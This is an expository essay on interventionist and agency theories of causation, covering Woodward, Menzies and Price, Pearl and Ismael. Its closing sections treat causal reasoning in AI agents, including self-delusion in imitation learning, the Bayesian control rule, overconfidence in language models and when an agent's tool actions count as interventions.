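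The rule against routes that bypass the drug leads to another regress. To find out whether the coin affects recovery except through the drug, the doctor has to hold drug-taking fixed and see whether treatment still makes a difference. The doctor can do this by comparing the placebo group with the untreated patients. Neither group takes the drug, yet their recovery rates differ. But holding drug-taking fixed is itself an intervention, so it has to meet the four conditions too.

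Woodward has objected that we know perfectly well that a coin toss can serve as an intervention in a randomised trial. Baumgartner agrees, but asks how we could know this if causation is what Woodward says it is, since applying the definitions leads back into the regress. We might rely on a rule of thumb, as a shopper judges by the price whether a ring is gold. Baumgartner replies that price is a usable sign of gold only because somebody can test the metal chemically and check that the two go together. Nobody can complete the corresponding check for Woodward's definition in even a single case. Baumgartner concludes that our confidence in coin tosses shows that we don't understand causation in Woodward's terms.

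He also doesn't think it is enough to assume that some variable is an intervention variable. He gives an example with four variables whose correlations fit four different causal structures. Assuming that one variable is an intervention variable singles out one structure, but assuming this of another variable singles out a different one. Both inferences are valid, but at most one of the assumptions is true.

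Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, are more willing to stipulate what counts as an intervention. They imagine a sealed box with a row of knobs and a row of meters showing voltages, and ask whether the third knob intervenes only on the third voltage. One could open the box and trace the wires from knobs to voltages, but that is no easier than tracing the wires between voltages, which is what we wanted to learn about. They propose to declare certain actions elementary and to define the causal structure so that each elementary action changes the mechanism of just one variable. This ends the regress but makes causal direction depend on the choice of elementary actions. That dependence is hard to accept for voltages. It seems more reasonable for something like gross national product, where it is unclear which of many possible policies would count as intervening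 on that variable and nothing else.

Gijsbers and de Bruin give the best answer on Woodward's behalf by separating what "cause" means from how anyone could begin to find causes. They compare Woodward's account with defining a law as a rule made by the legislature, and the legislature as the body that the laws authorise to make laws. Nobody could use these definitions to identify the first law, but they might still capture everything we mean by "law". Anyone who insists that a definition must come with a method for applying it is assuming a theory of meaning that Woodward need not accept.

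Gijsbers and de Bruin propose that causal knowledge begins with agency. Someone who notices that the sun tends to set after they yawn in the evening can test the connection by not yawning one night, or by yawning at noon. They don't need to know what causes their yawns, because in our world whims rarely share a cause with the events that follow them. Gijsbers and de Bruin admit exceptions, but they need only claim that these are rare. For example, if a neuroscientist detected the brain state that precedes your raising your hand and made a machine beep just after you raised it, you would wrongly conclude that raising your hand causes the beep. Their proposal also meets Baumgartner's point about the gold ring. The agency notion is an earlier version of the concept of causation, which people later improved, so nobody has to validate it as a sign of something else.

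The drug trial supports agency theories, although it might look like another exception. A doctor who concludes "by treating people openly I help them recover" is right, because the treatment gives patients hope, which helps them recover. The mistake is to infer from this that the chemical in the pill helps. Judgements about one's own actions can't settle whether it does, and the four conditions that define an intervention are useful for answering that question.

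The comparison with laws is less reassuring than Gijsbers and de Bruin suggest. Two rival parliaments, each authorised only by its own laws, would fit the definition equally well. Gijsbers and de Bruin accept that Woodward's theory has the same limitation, since it rules out some combinations of causal claims but doesn't settle whether any particular claim is true. We therefore need something besides the definitions to choose between consistent rivals. Strandin argues on related grounds that Woodward's theory is viciously circular as a definition of causation and too weak to explain what causation is. He keeps part of it as a theory of intervention, which can justify rules of causal inference and explain why we learn more from experiments than from observation. This seems right, because a researcher who already has some causal knowledge can use the four conditions to get more, which is all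 a trial requires.

### Omissions, blocked blockers and hope

Unlike energy-transfer theorists, Woodward counts omissions, such as the gardener's failure to water the plant, as causes. He and the energy-transfer theorists also disagree about double prevention, which means removing something that would have blocked an effect. Some cancer drugs work by disabling a protein that holds back immune cells, which then attack the tumour. The energy for the attack comes from the cells, and the drug only removes an obstacle. A strict energy-transfer theorist has to say that the drug doesn't cause the tumour to shrink. Yet in a trial that met all four conditions, tumours would shrink in the patients who got the drug. Woodward counts that as causation, and most oncologists would readily agree.

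Many philosophers think that mental states supervene on brain states, meaning that a person's state of mind can't differ unless something in the brain differs too. Baumgartner points out that nobody could then intervene on a mental state alone. Any change to a patient's hope would come with a change in the brain, and the brain state presumably affects recovery by a route of its own. Interventions on hope would therefore break the fourth condition, and by Woodward's 2003 definition hope would not cause recovery after all. One could avoid this unwelcome result by changing the definition to exempt the brain state that underlies hope from the list of competing causes, since it isn't a rival to hope in the way that hope is a rival to the drug.

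### Moving the moon

Woodward defines a cause in terms of a *possible* intervention, and philosophers disagree about how much that word should require. On the most permissive view, it is enough to set X to a new value in the equations and calculate what follows, without asking how anything could bring the change about. Woodward calls this a setting intervention and finds it in Pearl's definition. On the alternative view, X is a cause only if an intervention on it is possible in some stronger sense.

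The moon's gravity causes the tides. On the setting view this is easy to establish, because Newton's theory gives different tides for a different pull. But any real process that shifted the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, would probably also pull on the oceans directly. That would violate the condition that an intervention affect the tides only through the moon's pull, so there may be no physically possible intervention on the moon with respect to the tides. Woodward replies that the intervention need not be physically possible, as long as a well-supported theory gives a coherent answer about what would happen if the moon's pull changed and nothing else interfered. Physicists reason this way about a force that acts for a single instant, although presumably no such force exists.

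That standard is so lenient that one may wonder why Woodward doesn't accept the setting view. One reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credit to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, is that we can calculate in both directions. We could rewrite the equation with the moon's pull on the left, plug in different tides, and work out how the moon would have to differ, but nobody would conclude that the tides cause the moon's pull. Woodward says that possible interventions on the moon would change the tides, while possible interventions on the tides would not change the moon's pull. This gives the right direction, but he concedes that the asymmetry is in a sense built into his conditions. It depends less on the requirement that interventions be possible than on the causal content of the four conditions.

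Requiring that interventions be possible matters more when we have no idea what changing the supposed cause would amount to. Take the claim that being a raven causes a bird to be black. We can write down a variable with the values "raven" and "kitten" and an equation linking it to colour, so the setting view gives us no reason to reject the claim. Woodward doubts that we understand what it would be to turn a raven into a kitten, and would rather ask about the genes that control pigment. Some statisticians hold that claims about the effects of race or gender are unclear for the same reason. In physics, measurements on two entangled particles are correlated by law, however far apart they are, but nobody can use one particle to control the other. Most physicists deny that either causes the other. Requiring possible interventions supports their position, whereas the setting view seems to make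 the relation causal.

Alexander Reutlinger and Luke Glynn would replace Woodward's notion of intervention with a small miracle that changes X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* objects that, without causal information, it is unclear where to insert the miracle. In the drug trial, a miracle that put the drug into a patient's stomach unnoticed would show that the drug does nothing. If the miracle made the doctor change their mind and hand over the pills, recovery would become more likely. To prefer the first miracle, one must already know that the second also affects recovery by giving the patient hope.

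Strandin finds a critical ambiguity in Woodward's talk of possible interventions, and traces it partly to uncertainty about what the theory is for. If the theory is meant to guide experiments, merely setting a variable to some value can mislead. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. On paper, one can add an hour of exercise and leave the rest alone, but the day then has 25 hours. A trial of exercise has to take the hour from another activity, and taking it from sleep may well affect a person's health differently than taking it from work.

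## The earthquake and the machine agent

Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, yet nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price chose this example as a hard case for their own theory, on which a cause is a means that a free agent could use to bring about the effect.

One answer is that anyone who could manipulate the plates could produce earthquakes that way. As Price recalls, he and Menzies rejected this answer because of a difficulty familiar from theories of colour. A green surface that turned red whenever light fell on it would look red to anyone who checked, even though it was green in the dark. Similarly, an agent strong enough to push a continent might disturb whatever connects friction with earthquakes.

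They relied on resemblance instead. They argued that when we can use one event to bring about another, we can do so because of certain intrinsic features of the situation that are not themselves causal. If another situation has the same features, we may infer that it contains the same causal relation. Seismologists can manipulate artificial models of plates, so if the real plates resemble the models, friction causes earthquakes there too.

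Woodward objects, as he did to von Wright, that the resemblance has to be of the right kind. Small models often fail to scale up, because processes that hardly matter in a laboratory can become important over hundreds of kilometres. In a good model, the same causal processes operate as in the real earthquake, and Woodward sees no way to say this without causal terms. Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, mentions another example, in which somebody learns about day and night by changing the Earth's rotation in a computer model of the solar system. This person changes only a number in a program, and can learn about the Earth from the result only because the programmers put in the right laws.

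Price replies that Woodward has the same problem. Woodward also believes that there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, and that they don't work backwards there. He must be relying either on non-causal similarities or on general principles, such as that moving a process to another place makes no difference to it. Menzies and Price can rely on these too. This is a good answer to the charge that agency theories can't cover remote causes, but it doesn't rescue the 1993 theory. Woodward can use causal knowledge to decide which situations resemble each other, but Menzies and Price can't, because unlike him they promised a reductive analysis.

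### No causation without manipulation

Some statisticians have a slogan, "no causation without manipulation", which would rule out many causes more familiar than the movement of continental plates. Pearl (2018) argues against it in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. He mainly disputes the position of the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined, because people can lower their body mass index by dieting or by exercising, and the two methods may lead to different death rates even if the resulting index is the same.

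Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) changes obesity directly, without going through diet or exercise. He compares obesity with the pressure in a tyre. We can change the pressure only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, and each of these has side effects, but pressure still has a definite effect on how bumpy the ride is. Similarly, researchers may be able to vary cigarette advertising but not smoking itself. They still want to know how smoking affects cancer, because that effect is much the same across cultures, while people's response to advertising varies more.

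Pearl states the point more bluntly in *Causation without Manipulation* (2015), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He writes that the do-operation has "nothing to do with interventions in the real world". A modeller builds a model by asking which other variables each variable responds to, and need not think about manipulation. We can then use the complete model to work out what Mary's salary would have been if she had been a man, although nobody could bring that about. Pearl thinks people who find such questions meaningless are confusing the difficulty of building a model with the much easier task of using one.

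On this view, the earthquake case is no harder than the case of the moon and the tides, since seismologists can use a model to calculate what would have happened with less friction. Menzies and Price can't adopt this solution because the model's equations must already run from cause to effect.

Hernán and Taubman have a better case than the comparison with tyres suggests. A tyre responds to its pressure however that pressure came about, but someone who has lost five kilos of fat and someone who has lost five kilos of muscle may have the same body mass index and quite different health prospects. Pearl concedes that the index is a crude proxy and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors. This resolves much of the dispute, because the method of manipulation stops mattering once the variables capture everything the body responds to, though it can matter a great deal until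 then.

### Would other agents find other causes?

Critics also objected that the agency theory makes causation depend on human beings. Tectonic plates caused earthquakes long before there were people, and they would still have done so if people had evolved with different abilities.

Menzies and Price answered by comparing causation to colour. Sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because we describe the distant past by the standards we actually have. Similarly, we can fix on the powers that agents actually have and apply the resulting concept to times and possible worlds without agents. The plates then count as causes in those worlds too.

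David Lewis complained that a similar manoeuvre in the theory of value makes the worry harder to express without making it go away. The same is true here. We wanted to know whether differently built agents, applying their own standards, would disagree with us, and if so, whether either side would be wrong. Learning that we would go on applying our own standards doesn't answer those questions.

Menzies and Price also argued that such disagreement would hardly ever arise. Someone who can lift only pebbles and someone who can lift boulders will both conclude that a falling rock can dam a stream, as long as both reason by resemblance. So the extent of an agent's powers doesn't affect which causal relations it recognises. Only a being with no agency would differ, such as the intelligent trees imagined by the philosopher Michael Dummett, which can observe the world but never act on it.

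Price now thinks he and Menzies were wrong about this. His later view, causal perspectivalism, is that the distinction between cause and effect depends on the situation of the agent who draws it. His main example involves entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which in our part of the universe increases towards what we call the future. Physicists use this increase to explain why we have records of the past but not of the future. Price imagines agents in a region where entropy increases the other way. They would remember what we call the future and act on what we call the past, so they would take our effects to be causes.

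Price thinks neither side would be mistaken. He compares "cause" with "foreigner", a word we apply to people across a border and they apply to us. Foreigners are real, and there are plenty of facts to discover about them, but being foreign is less objective than people who have never travelled may think.

His account of deliberation shows how agents might also differ in more ordinary ways. An agent's options are whatever they believe they can decide, directly or indirectly, and everything else is a fixture. Anything the agent could know before deciding has to be a fixture, because nobody can treat a question as both settled and up to them. Suppose a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but we don't usually say that the stranger's absence caused the death, because we treat what distant strangers do as fixed. Woodward discusses cases like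 this and admits that our causal judgements depend partly on what we regard as a "serious possibility".

Otherwise Woodward is an objectivist. When we bring about B by bringing about A, he says, we exploit a relation between them that would have existed without us. Agency helps to explain why we developed a concept of causation, but it doesn't make causal claims true. He thinks the opposite view credits human beings with "god-like powers".

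Price answers by imagining a distant region that we can reach only through two wormholes. If we sent a clock through each, the two clocks would run in opposite directions in time when they came out. Which events there we could use to manipulate which others would depend on the wormhole we used. An objectivist has to say that causation in that region really runs one way, but can't explain how anyone would find out which.

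In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) takes a middle position. Suppose another planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Most philosophers would say it isn't water, whatever the inhabitants call it. Similarly, we could say that Price's time-reversed agents use the word "cause" for a different relation. Ismael put the case to students and to friends outside philosophy, and found that most had no strong opinion and the rest disagreed. That is unsurprising, since nobody has needed to discuss causes with such beings. Ismael concludes that our causal claims are about the world and not about us, although facts about us explain why we are so interested in this relation.

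What the world contains, on Ismael's account, is a structure of facts about how things would vary together, with no direction built in. Suppose a puck slides without friction at two metres per second. Its position now and its position a second later satisfy

Later = Earlier + 2

We can treat the earlier position as the input and ask how changing it would affect the later one, or we can write Earlier = Later − 2 and ask how changing the later position would affect the earlier one. Both questions have answers, but only the first is much use to creatures who remember the past and plan for the future. Ismael finds this view in Pearl, who wrote that the direction we associate with cause and effect comes from how we "carve up the universe" into inputs and the variables that depend on them. Physicists similarly discovered that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer's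 state of motion, although people had used the word competently without knowing this.

This seems the best account of Price's time-reversed agents, as long as we don't exaggerate how much freedom it gives us. An agent's situation may settle whether to reason forward or backward in time, but nobody can make a barometer control the weather by choosing to treat its reading as an input.

### A causal agent built from parts

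In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) describe a simple machine that they think would have a causal viewpoint. In *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) use the machine to answer the objection that agency theories are too centred on human beings.

The machine has an actuator, which does work on the surroundings, for instance by firing a particle. It also has a sensor, on which the surroundings do work, for instance when a particle hits it. A memory records each action and each sensor reading. The learning machine contains an emulator, which uses a copy of the action record to predict the next reading, and a comparator, which checks the prediction against the actual reading. The comparator sends any error back to the emulator, which adjusts. Once the errors are small enough, the emulator contains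 a reliable function from what the machine does to what it senses. Evans and colleagues count this function as the machine's causal knowledge.

In Milburn and Shrapnel's example, the machine fires particles towards a small energy barrier that it can't observe directly. At first, half of the particles have too little energy to cross the barrier, so they bounce back, while the rest go over it and never return. The machine gets a reward for each particle that comes back, so it learns to fire almost only low-energy particles. An outside observer who can't read the machine's records sees only a source that used to heat a distant absorber and now heats it less. The observer can explain everything they see with thermodynamics, without mentioning causes.

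The machine needs a supply of low-entropy energy, such as a battery. A sensor that jitters at random can't register anything, so it has to stay in a known "ready" state until something disturbs it, then return to that state. The actuator has to do the same, and the memory has to start blank. Learning also reduces entropy. When the machine is equally likely to fire either kind of particle, the entropy of its choices is one bit. If it learns to fire low-energy particles 99% of the time, that entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy must rise elsewhere to compensate, so the machine gives off heat. It could not work in a universe where everything was at the same temperature.

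These processes run in only one direction because some energy escapes as heat when the actuator fires or the sensor registers a hit. The machine can therefore affect only what lies thermodynamically downstream of its actuator, and learn only about what lies upstream of its sensor. The function it learns runs from actions to later readings. According to Evans and colleagues, this is why the machine sees causes as coming before their effects. Woodward had complained that Menzies and Price never explained what it means to "project" causation onto the world. For Evans and colleagues, it means that the agent attributes the function it has learned from its own records to the things outside it.

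The model shows that a causal viewpoint need not be a human one. It also suggests why agents agree. Two machines with the same kinds of sensor, actuator and learning machine should arrive at nearly the same function, even though their records differ. Evans and colleagues regard this agreement as a kind of objectivity that holds only among agents who share a perspective. They still hold that there is no causation without agents of some kind, so they have answered the charge that the theory is human-centred but not Woodward's more general objection.

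Milburn and Shrapnel also assume that a computer could simulate any physical process, which guarantees that a sufficiently complex learning machine could emulate whatever it encounters. They simply assume that machines with all the required features exist or can be built. A less obvious assumption is that nothing else connects the machine's actions with its readings. Suppose there is no barrier, but a wind sometimes blows every particle back and also cools the source, so that it fires low-energy particles. Low-energy shots and returning particles would still go together, and the emulator would predict the readings well. The machine would be in the same position as the gloomy experimenter with the barometer, and would discover its mistake only when it started firing low-energy particles on calm days. So the model gives a physical account of how an agent could learn about causes, but it doesn't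 define causation without relying on causal conditions.

Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, also traces the direction of causation to thermodynamics, but places it in the world and not only in the agent. A crater on the moon is a trace of an earlier impact even if nobody ever looks at it. In practice the two accounts are hard to separate, because an agent can run only where it has a supply of low-entropy energy. Evans and colleagues allow that distant parts of the universe may have opposite thermodynamic directions, and that agents there would disagree with us about what causes what. Any machine we build will share our thermodynamic direction, so this particular disagreement should not arise between people and AI systems.

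### Agents with other sensors, variables and powers

Differences in sensors are more likely. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that can only emit and detect light. It would learn how light behaves but could detect nothing else. Scientific instruments can help an agent detect more, but only if it can operate them and read their output. An artificial agent of this kind might predict all its own readings perfectly while causing harm that none of its sensors register. Its comparator would never report an error, because it checks only predictions about those readings.

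Popa argues that the choice of variables also brings the agent back into Woodward's theory. Woodward defines a direct cause relative to a set of variables, and somebody has to choose the set. A drug may be a direct cause of recovery in one model and an indirect cause in another that includes the bacteria it kills. Woodward replies that adding variables can reveal new causal relations but can't hide those already found, and that once we have chosen the variables, the relations among them are facts about the world. Popa answers that researchers may disagree about which possibilities are serious, and so choose sets that are not just finer or coarser versions of each other. People therefore choose which causal questions to ask, but Popa's argument doesn't show that they also decide the answers.

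A poor choice of variables can still lead two agents to contradict each other. Suppose that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, raises the risk of heart disease, and another, HDL, lowers it by the same amount:

Total = LDL + HDL  
Risk = LDL − HDL

Suppose two machines can measure only total cholesterol. One raises it by 10 with a food that adds LDL, and the risk goes up by 10. The other raises it by 10 with a drug that adds HDL, and the risk goes down by 10. Each machine has an accurate record of its own experiments but would be badly wrong about the other's. Somebody who can measure both kinds of cholesterol can explain both results, so the machines' views are not two equally good perspectives on what cholesterol does.

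Such a reconciliation may not always be possible in quantum physics. Evans and colleagues point out that an agent that measures electric fields and an agent that counts photons will learn different causal relations from the same light. In *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, Evans (2025) argues that even the division of the world into a system and its environment depends on how an agent is built, which would make quantum mechanics a specifically human description. That argument relies on a disputed interpretation of the theory, and it gives little reason to expect a similar difficulty with cholesterol or traffic.

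Agents may also differ in their powers, but Popa argues that they can still agree about causes if they ask whether X is a means of bringing about Y, rather than whether they themselves can bring about Y through X. For example, an accountant who can't afford to give up the job can still see that shorter working hours would improve their writing. Popa concludes that causation depends on agency only through the structure of deliberation, which all agents share. But once the question leaves out anyone's particular powers, the answer is hard to tell apart from Woodward's claim that an intervention on X would change Y.

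An agent's powers do affect which causes it pays attention to. A machine that could contact every doctor in the country at once would have no reason to treat distant strangers as part of the fixed background. It might well count their absence among the causes of the patient's death, since it could have sent one of them. We would agree with the machine that the patient would have lived if a stranger had arrived with antibiotics. But people making a causal model of the hospital would probably leave the strangers out, and then could not use the model to predict that the machine would call on them.

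## The AI that takes its own choice as evidence

One of two closed boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. A machine-learning model learns from records of the expert's choices, then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use this game in *Shaking the foundations* to explain self-delusion, an error in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

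The game has three variables:

Place := box 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise box 2  
Choice := Place  
Prize := yes if Choice matches Place, otherwise no

The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. They are still good enough for predicting the expert. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can infer by Bayes' rule that the prize is there. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if it holds the prize and with probability 0 if it doesn't, so

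P(place 1 | choice 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

When the model has to choose, it can only pick at random. Suppose it picks box 1 and then uses this choice the same way it used the expert's. The formula again gives a probability of 1 for a prize, as it would have if the model had picked box 2. But the model will find a frog half the time.

The formula goes wrong because its 1 and 0 describe how the expert chooses. The operation do(choice 1) replaces the second equation with Choice := box 1 and leaves the first alone, so the prize is still equally likely to be in either box. Opening box 1 yields a prize with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't:

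P(prize | do(choice 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The prize's place is a confounder, like the pressure that affects both the barometer and the storm.

If the boxes were made of glass, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. A model that can see the prize in box 1 learns nothing more about where the prize is from anyone's choice. It only has to work out the choice's effect on the outcome, which is the same under both methods.

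As with the barometer, the model can't determine from the records alone which equation to replace. Suppose the expert chose first and an assistant then hid the prize in the chosen box. The records would look identical, but choosing box 1 would guarantee a prize, so do(choice 1) would correctly give a probability of 1.

### The Bayesian control rule

Over a series of choices, the error can feed on itself. To avoid this, Ortega and colleagues choose each action from

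P(next action | do(past actions), past observations)

The agent keeps a weight for each hypothesis about its situation. When an observation arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. When the agent acts, it does not change the weights. To choose its next action, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and does what an expert would do if that hypothesis were true.

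They tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator who doesn't know which arm is best starts by giving each a 0.2 probability of being the best.

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Under the control rule, only the loss counts, and the probability that arm 3 is best falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. If the imitator also counts its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 0.33. The pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by six, and the loss divides them by three, so the odds double. An arm can therefore look better each time the imitator pulls it, even if every pull loses.

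In one of the three runs in which the imitator counted its own pulls, it chose arm 3 in nineteen of twenty rounds, although arm 1 was best and arm 3 paid out only five times. In another run it settled mostly on arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. In all three runs under the control rule, the imitator chose arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

Ortega and Braun (2009) introduce the rule in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* with a story about a statistician. She fits a model to some data and uses it to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to the real data and refit the model, because the simulation only reflects what she already believes. But suppose the source's next data depend on the simulation she hands in. She now has to take the simulation into account to interpret the new data, even though it still isn't evidence for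 her model. She can do this by treating the simulation as an intervention.

Ortega and Braun then imagine a designer who has built a specialist agent for each possible environment but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. They show that the control rule gives the agent whose behaviour stays closest, on average, to that of the right specialist, provided the calculation treats the agent's past actions as interventions. This differs from maximising expected reward, and *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) says the rule can be seen either as optimal by a new standard or as an approximation to the usual one.

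Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, mostly avoids the problem. Its models treat actions as inputs and don't assign them probabilities, so an action can't count as evidence. The problem appears when engineers train a model to predict a whole record, including the actions, as they do in the first stage of training a language model, and then let it act on its predictions.

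### Learning from experts and learning from attempts

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), a small model played a game where it had to set 15 switches to open a padlock. The first ten settings were the same in every game, and the last five varied at random. The model learned from experts who always knew the whole code, so in its training data the lock opened as soon as the expert set the last five switches. When the model played, it had to guess these five, and it expected its guesses to work.

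Douglas and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions of its own success were from the truth. This error fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after they trained the model further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. The model's success rate hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice can't reveal a random code. The expert games were still useful, because a model that learned only from random play opened the lock in about 0.05% of games.

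Training an AI on its own games works because the player making the choices doesn't know the code. Conditioning on a choice then gives the right answer, so the AI no longer needs a separate rule about interventions.

If the expert is available during training, another solution is what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action and then acts. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the training procedure penalises the model for having given that action a low probability. The game continues from what the model actually did, so the model also learns what follows from choices the expert wouldn't have made.

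Records of an absent expert can't replace this. Suppose the model picks box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1. The record doesn't show what was in box 2. Switching to a record in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because in that game the prize was in box 2. More records would have the same defect. Ortega and colleagues conclude that imitation from records alone requires assumptions about what the expert knew, and they leave open how to build those assumptions into training.

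A self-driving car can make a related mistake. In recordings of human drivers, hazards make people brake, and braking turns on a dashboard light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes how a system trained on such recordings may learn to brake whenever the light is already on, and so treat its own braking as a reason to keep braking.

An agent's choice can also mislead it about its own later choices. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first pick wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses, so the best plan is to pick three diamonds. Suppose a model learns from players who pick at random, then chooses its first card based on what winners usually picked first. Two thirds of the winners started with a heart,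 because most players who started with a diamond later picked a heart and lost.

After starting with a diamond, the model would pick two more, because winners who start with a diamond always do. It still underrates the diamond because it predicts that its own later picks will be as bad as those of the players it learned from. Repeatedly retraining it on its own winning games raises the probability that it starts with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining leads to an optimal policy, as long as the original players sometimes try every action.

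### Do language models make this mistake?

Douglas and colleagues describe how an AI might come to take its own choice as evidence. A language model that doesn't know who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell". That guess then becomes part of the input it uses to produce the next words. In most of its training text, people who named a paper's author had looked at the paper, so the model continues as though somebody had looked.

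The clearest test is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again with their first answer either shown or hidden. Some prompts also reported the answer of a second, fictitious model. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. Showing the answer raised the model's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it added no new information about the city. When the first answer was hidden, reporting that the second model agreed raised confidence by about 0.17.

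Copying doesn't explain this. In another test, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed it the answer it had given. Self-delusion would explain the extra confidence, but so would a habit of sticking to earlier commitments, which is how they interpret it. They also tested larger models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and found the same preference for an answer the model could see. All of these models are old, so the results may not hold for current systems.

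An experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer to a nonexistent observation. The experimenters inserted a short passage into an agent's reasoning about a grid, falsely claiming that the agent had looked at the grid again and found a different move to be correct. In cases where the agent had given its original move a probability of at least 0.95, the passage still changed its preferred move 62.5% of the time. The experimenters wrote the passage, so the result shows how easily such a claim sways an agent, but not how often agents make such claims themselves.

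Language models also tend to make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B could sustain a task for longer if it saw only its most recent steps. This resembles the card game, since a record full of mistakes suggests a careless author, and a good predictor will predict more mistakes from such an author. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models show the effect too, but it disappears when models reason at length before answering.

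Some training methods reproduce the expert's advantage on purpose. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model sees the correct solution, and a second copy, which doesn't, learns to match the first copy's word-by-word probabilities. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that the second copy picks up certainty without the evidence for it. After such training, Qwen3-8B answered 49% of a set of science questions correctly, while its average stated confidence was 97%. Before the training, the figures were 31% and 90%, an even wider gap. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to report its measured success rate instead, its average confidence dropped to 38%, which was somewhat too low.

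A language model should not ignore everything it has written, because it can learn from its own working. If it works out 17 × 24 step by step and writes down 408, the written result gives it information it could not have produced reliably in one step. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from such notes, because it would already know every consequence of its beliefs. Gemma 3's answer about latitude was a single letter with no working, so seeing it again was no reason for greater confidence.

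### When is an AI's action an intervention?

Many AI agents now act through tools, for instance by running code or writing to a database. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, state when such an action counts as an intervention on a variable X. The agent's control signal must determine the value of X, independently of X's usual direct causes and of the unmodelled factors that affect X. They call this Intervention Independence and prove that if it holds, then for every other variable Y

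P(Y | the agent sets X to x) = P(Y | do(X = x))

The proof requires that the agent's signal replace the equation for X and leave the others unchanged. Chang and Geng note that this condition fails when the action passes through the process the agent is reasoning about, as when the agent rephrases a prompt to the same language model.

It also fails when the agent reacts to a confounder. Suppose an agent looks after a web server that is busy half the time. Outages occur in 40% of busy hours and 10% of quiet ones, and restarting the server doesn't change the chance of an outage. The human operators used to restart it mostly when it was busy, and the agent learned to do the same. It restarts the server with probability 0.9 in a busy hour and 0.1 in a quiet one.

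| | Outage probability after a restart | Outage probability without a restart |
|---|---|---|
| All hours | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Busy hours | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Quiet hours | 0.1 | 0.1 |

From the top row, restarts appear to nearly triple the risk of an outage, but P(outage | do(restart)) is 0.25, the same as without a restart. The agent issued every command itself, yet its commands were correlated with how busy the server was, just as the needle settings were correlated with the pressure when the experimenter watched it.

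As stated, the condition is slightly too weak. Suppose the operators had instead restarted the server on a fixed timetable. The server's load would then not be one of the usual causes of a restart, so an agent that restarted the server in response to load would meet the condition as worded, but its log would be just as misleading. The agent's signal must also meet Woodward's third and fourth conditions, which rule out signals that affect the outcome by any route other than the restart or that correlate with the outcome's other causes.

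Useful agents have to react to what they see, so it would be unreasonable to demand that their actions be independent of everything. The lower rows of the table show what to ask for instead. Among busy hours, chance alone decides whether the agent restarts the server, so each restart is an intervention given that the hour is busy:

P(outage | busy, restart) = P(outage | busy, do(restart)) = 0.4

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers estimate effects in this form by comparing the expected outcomes under two interventions within a group that shares the same observed features. The agent's policy as a whole is only a soft intervention, since it still responds to the traffic. The comparison works only if the agent sometimes takes each action in each situation. If it restarted the server in every busy hour, its log would contain no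 busy hours without a restart to compare against.

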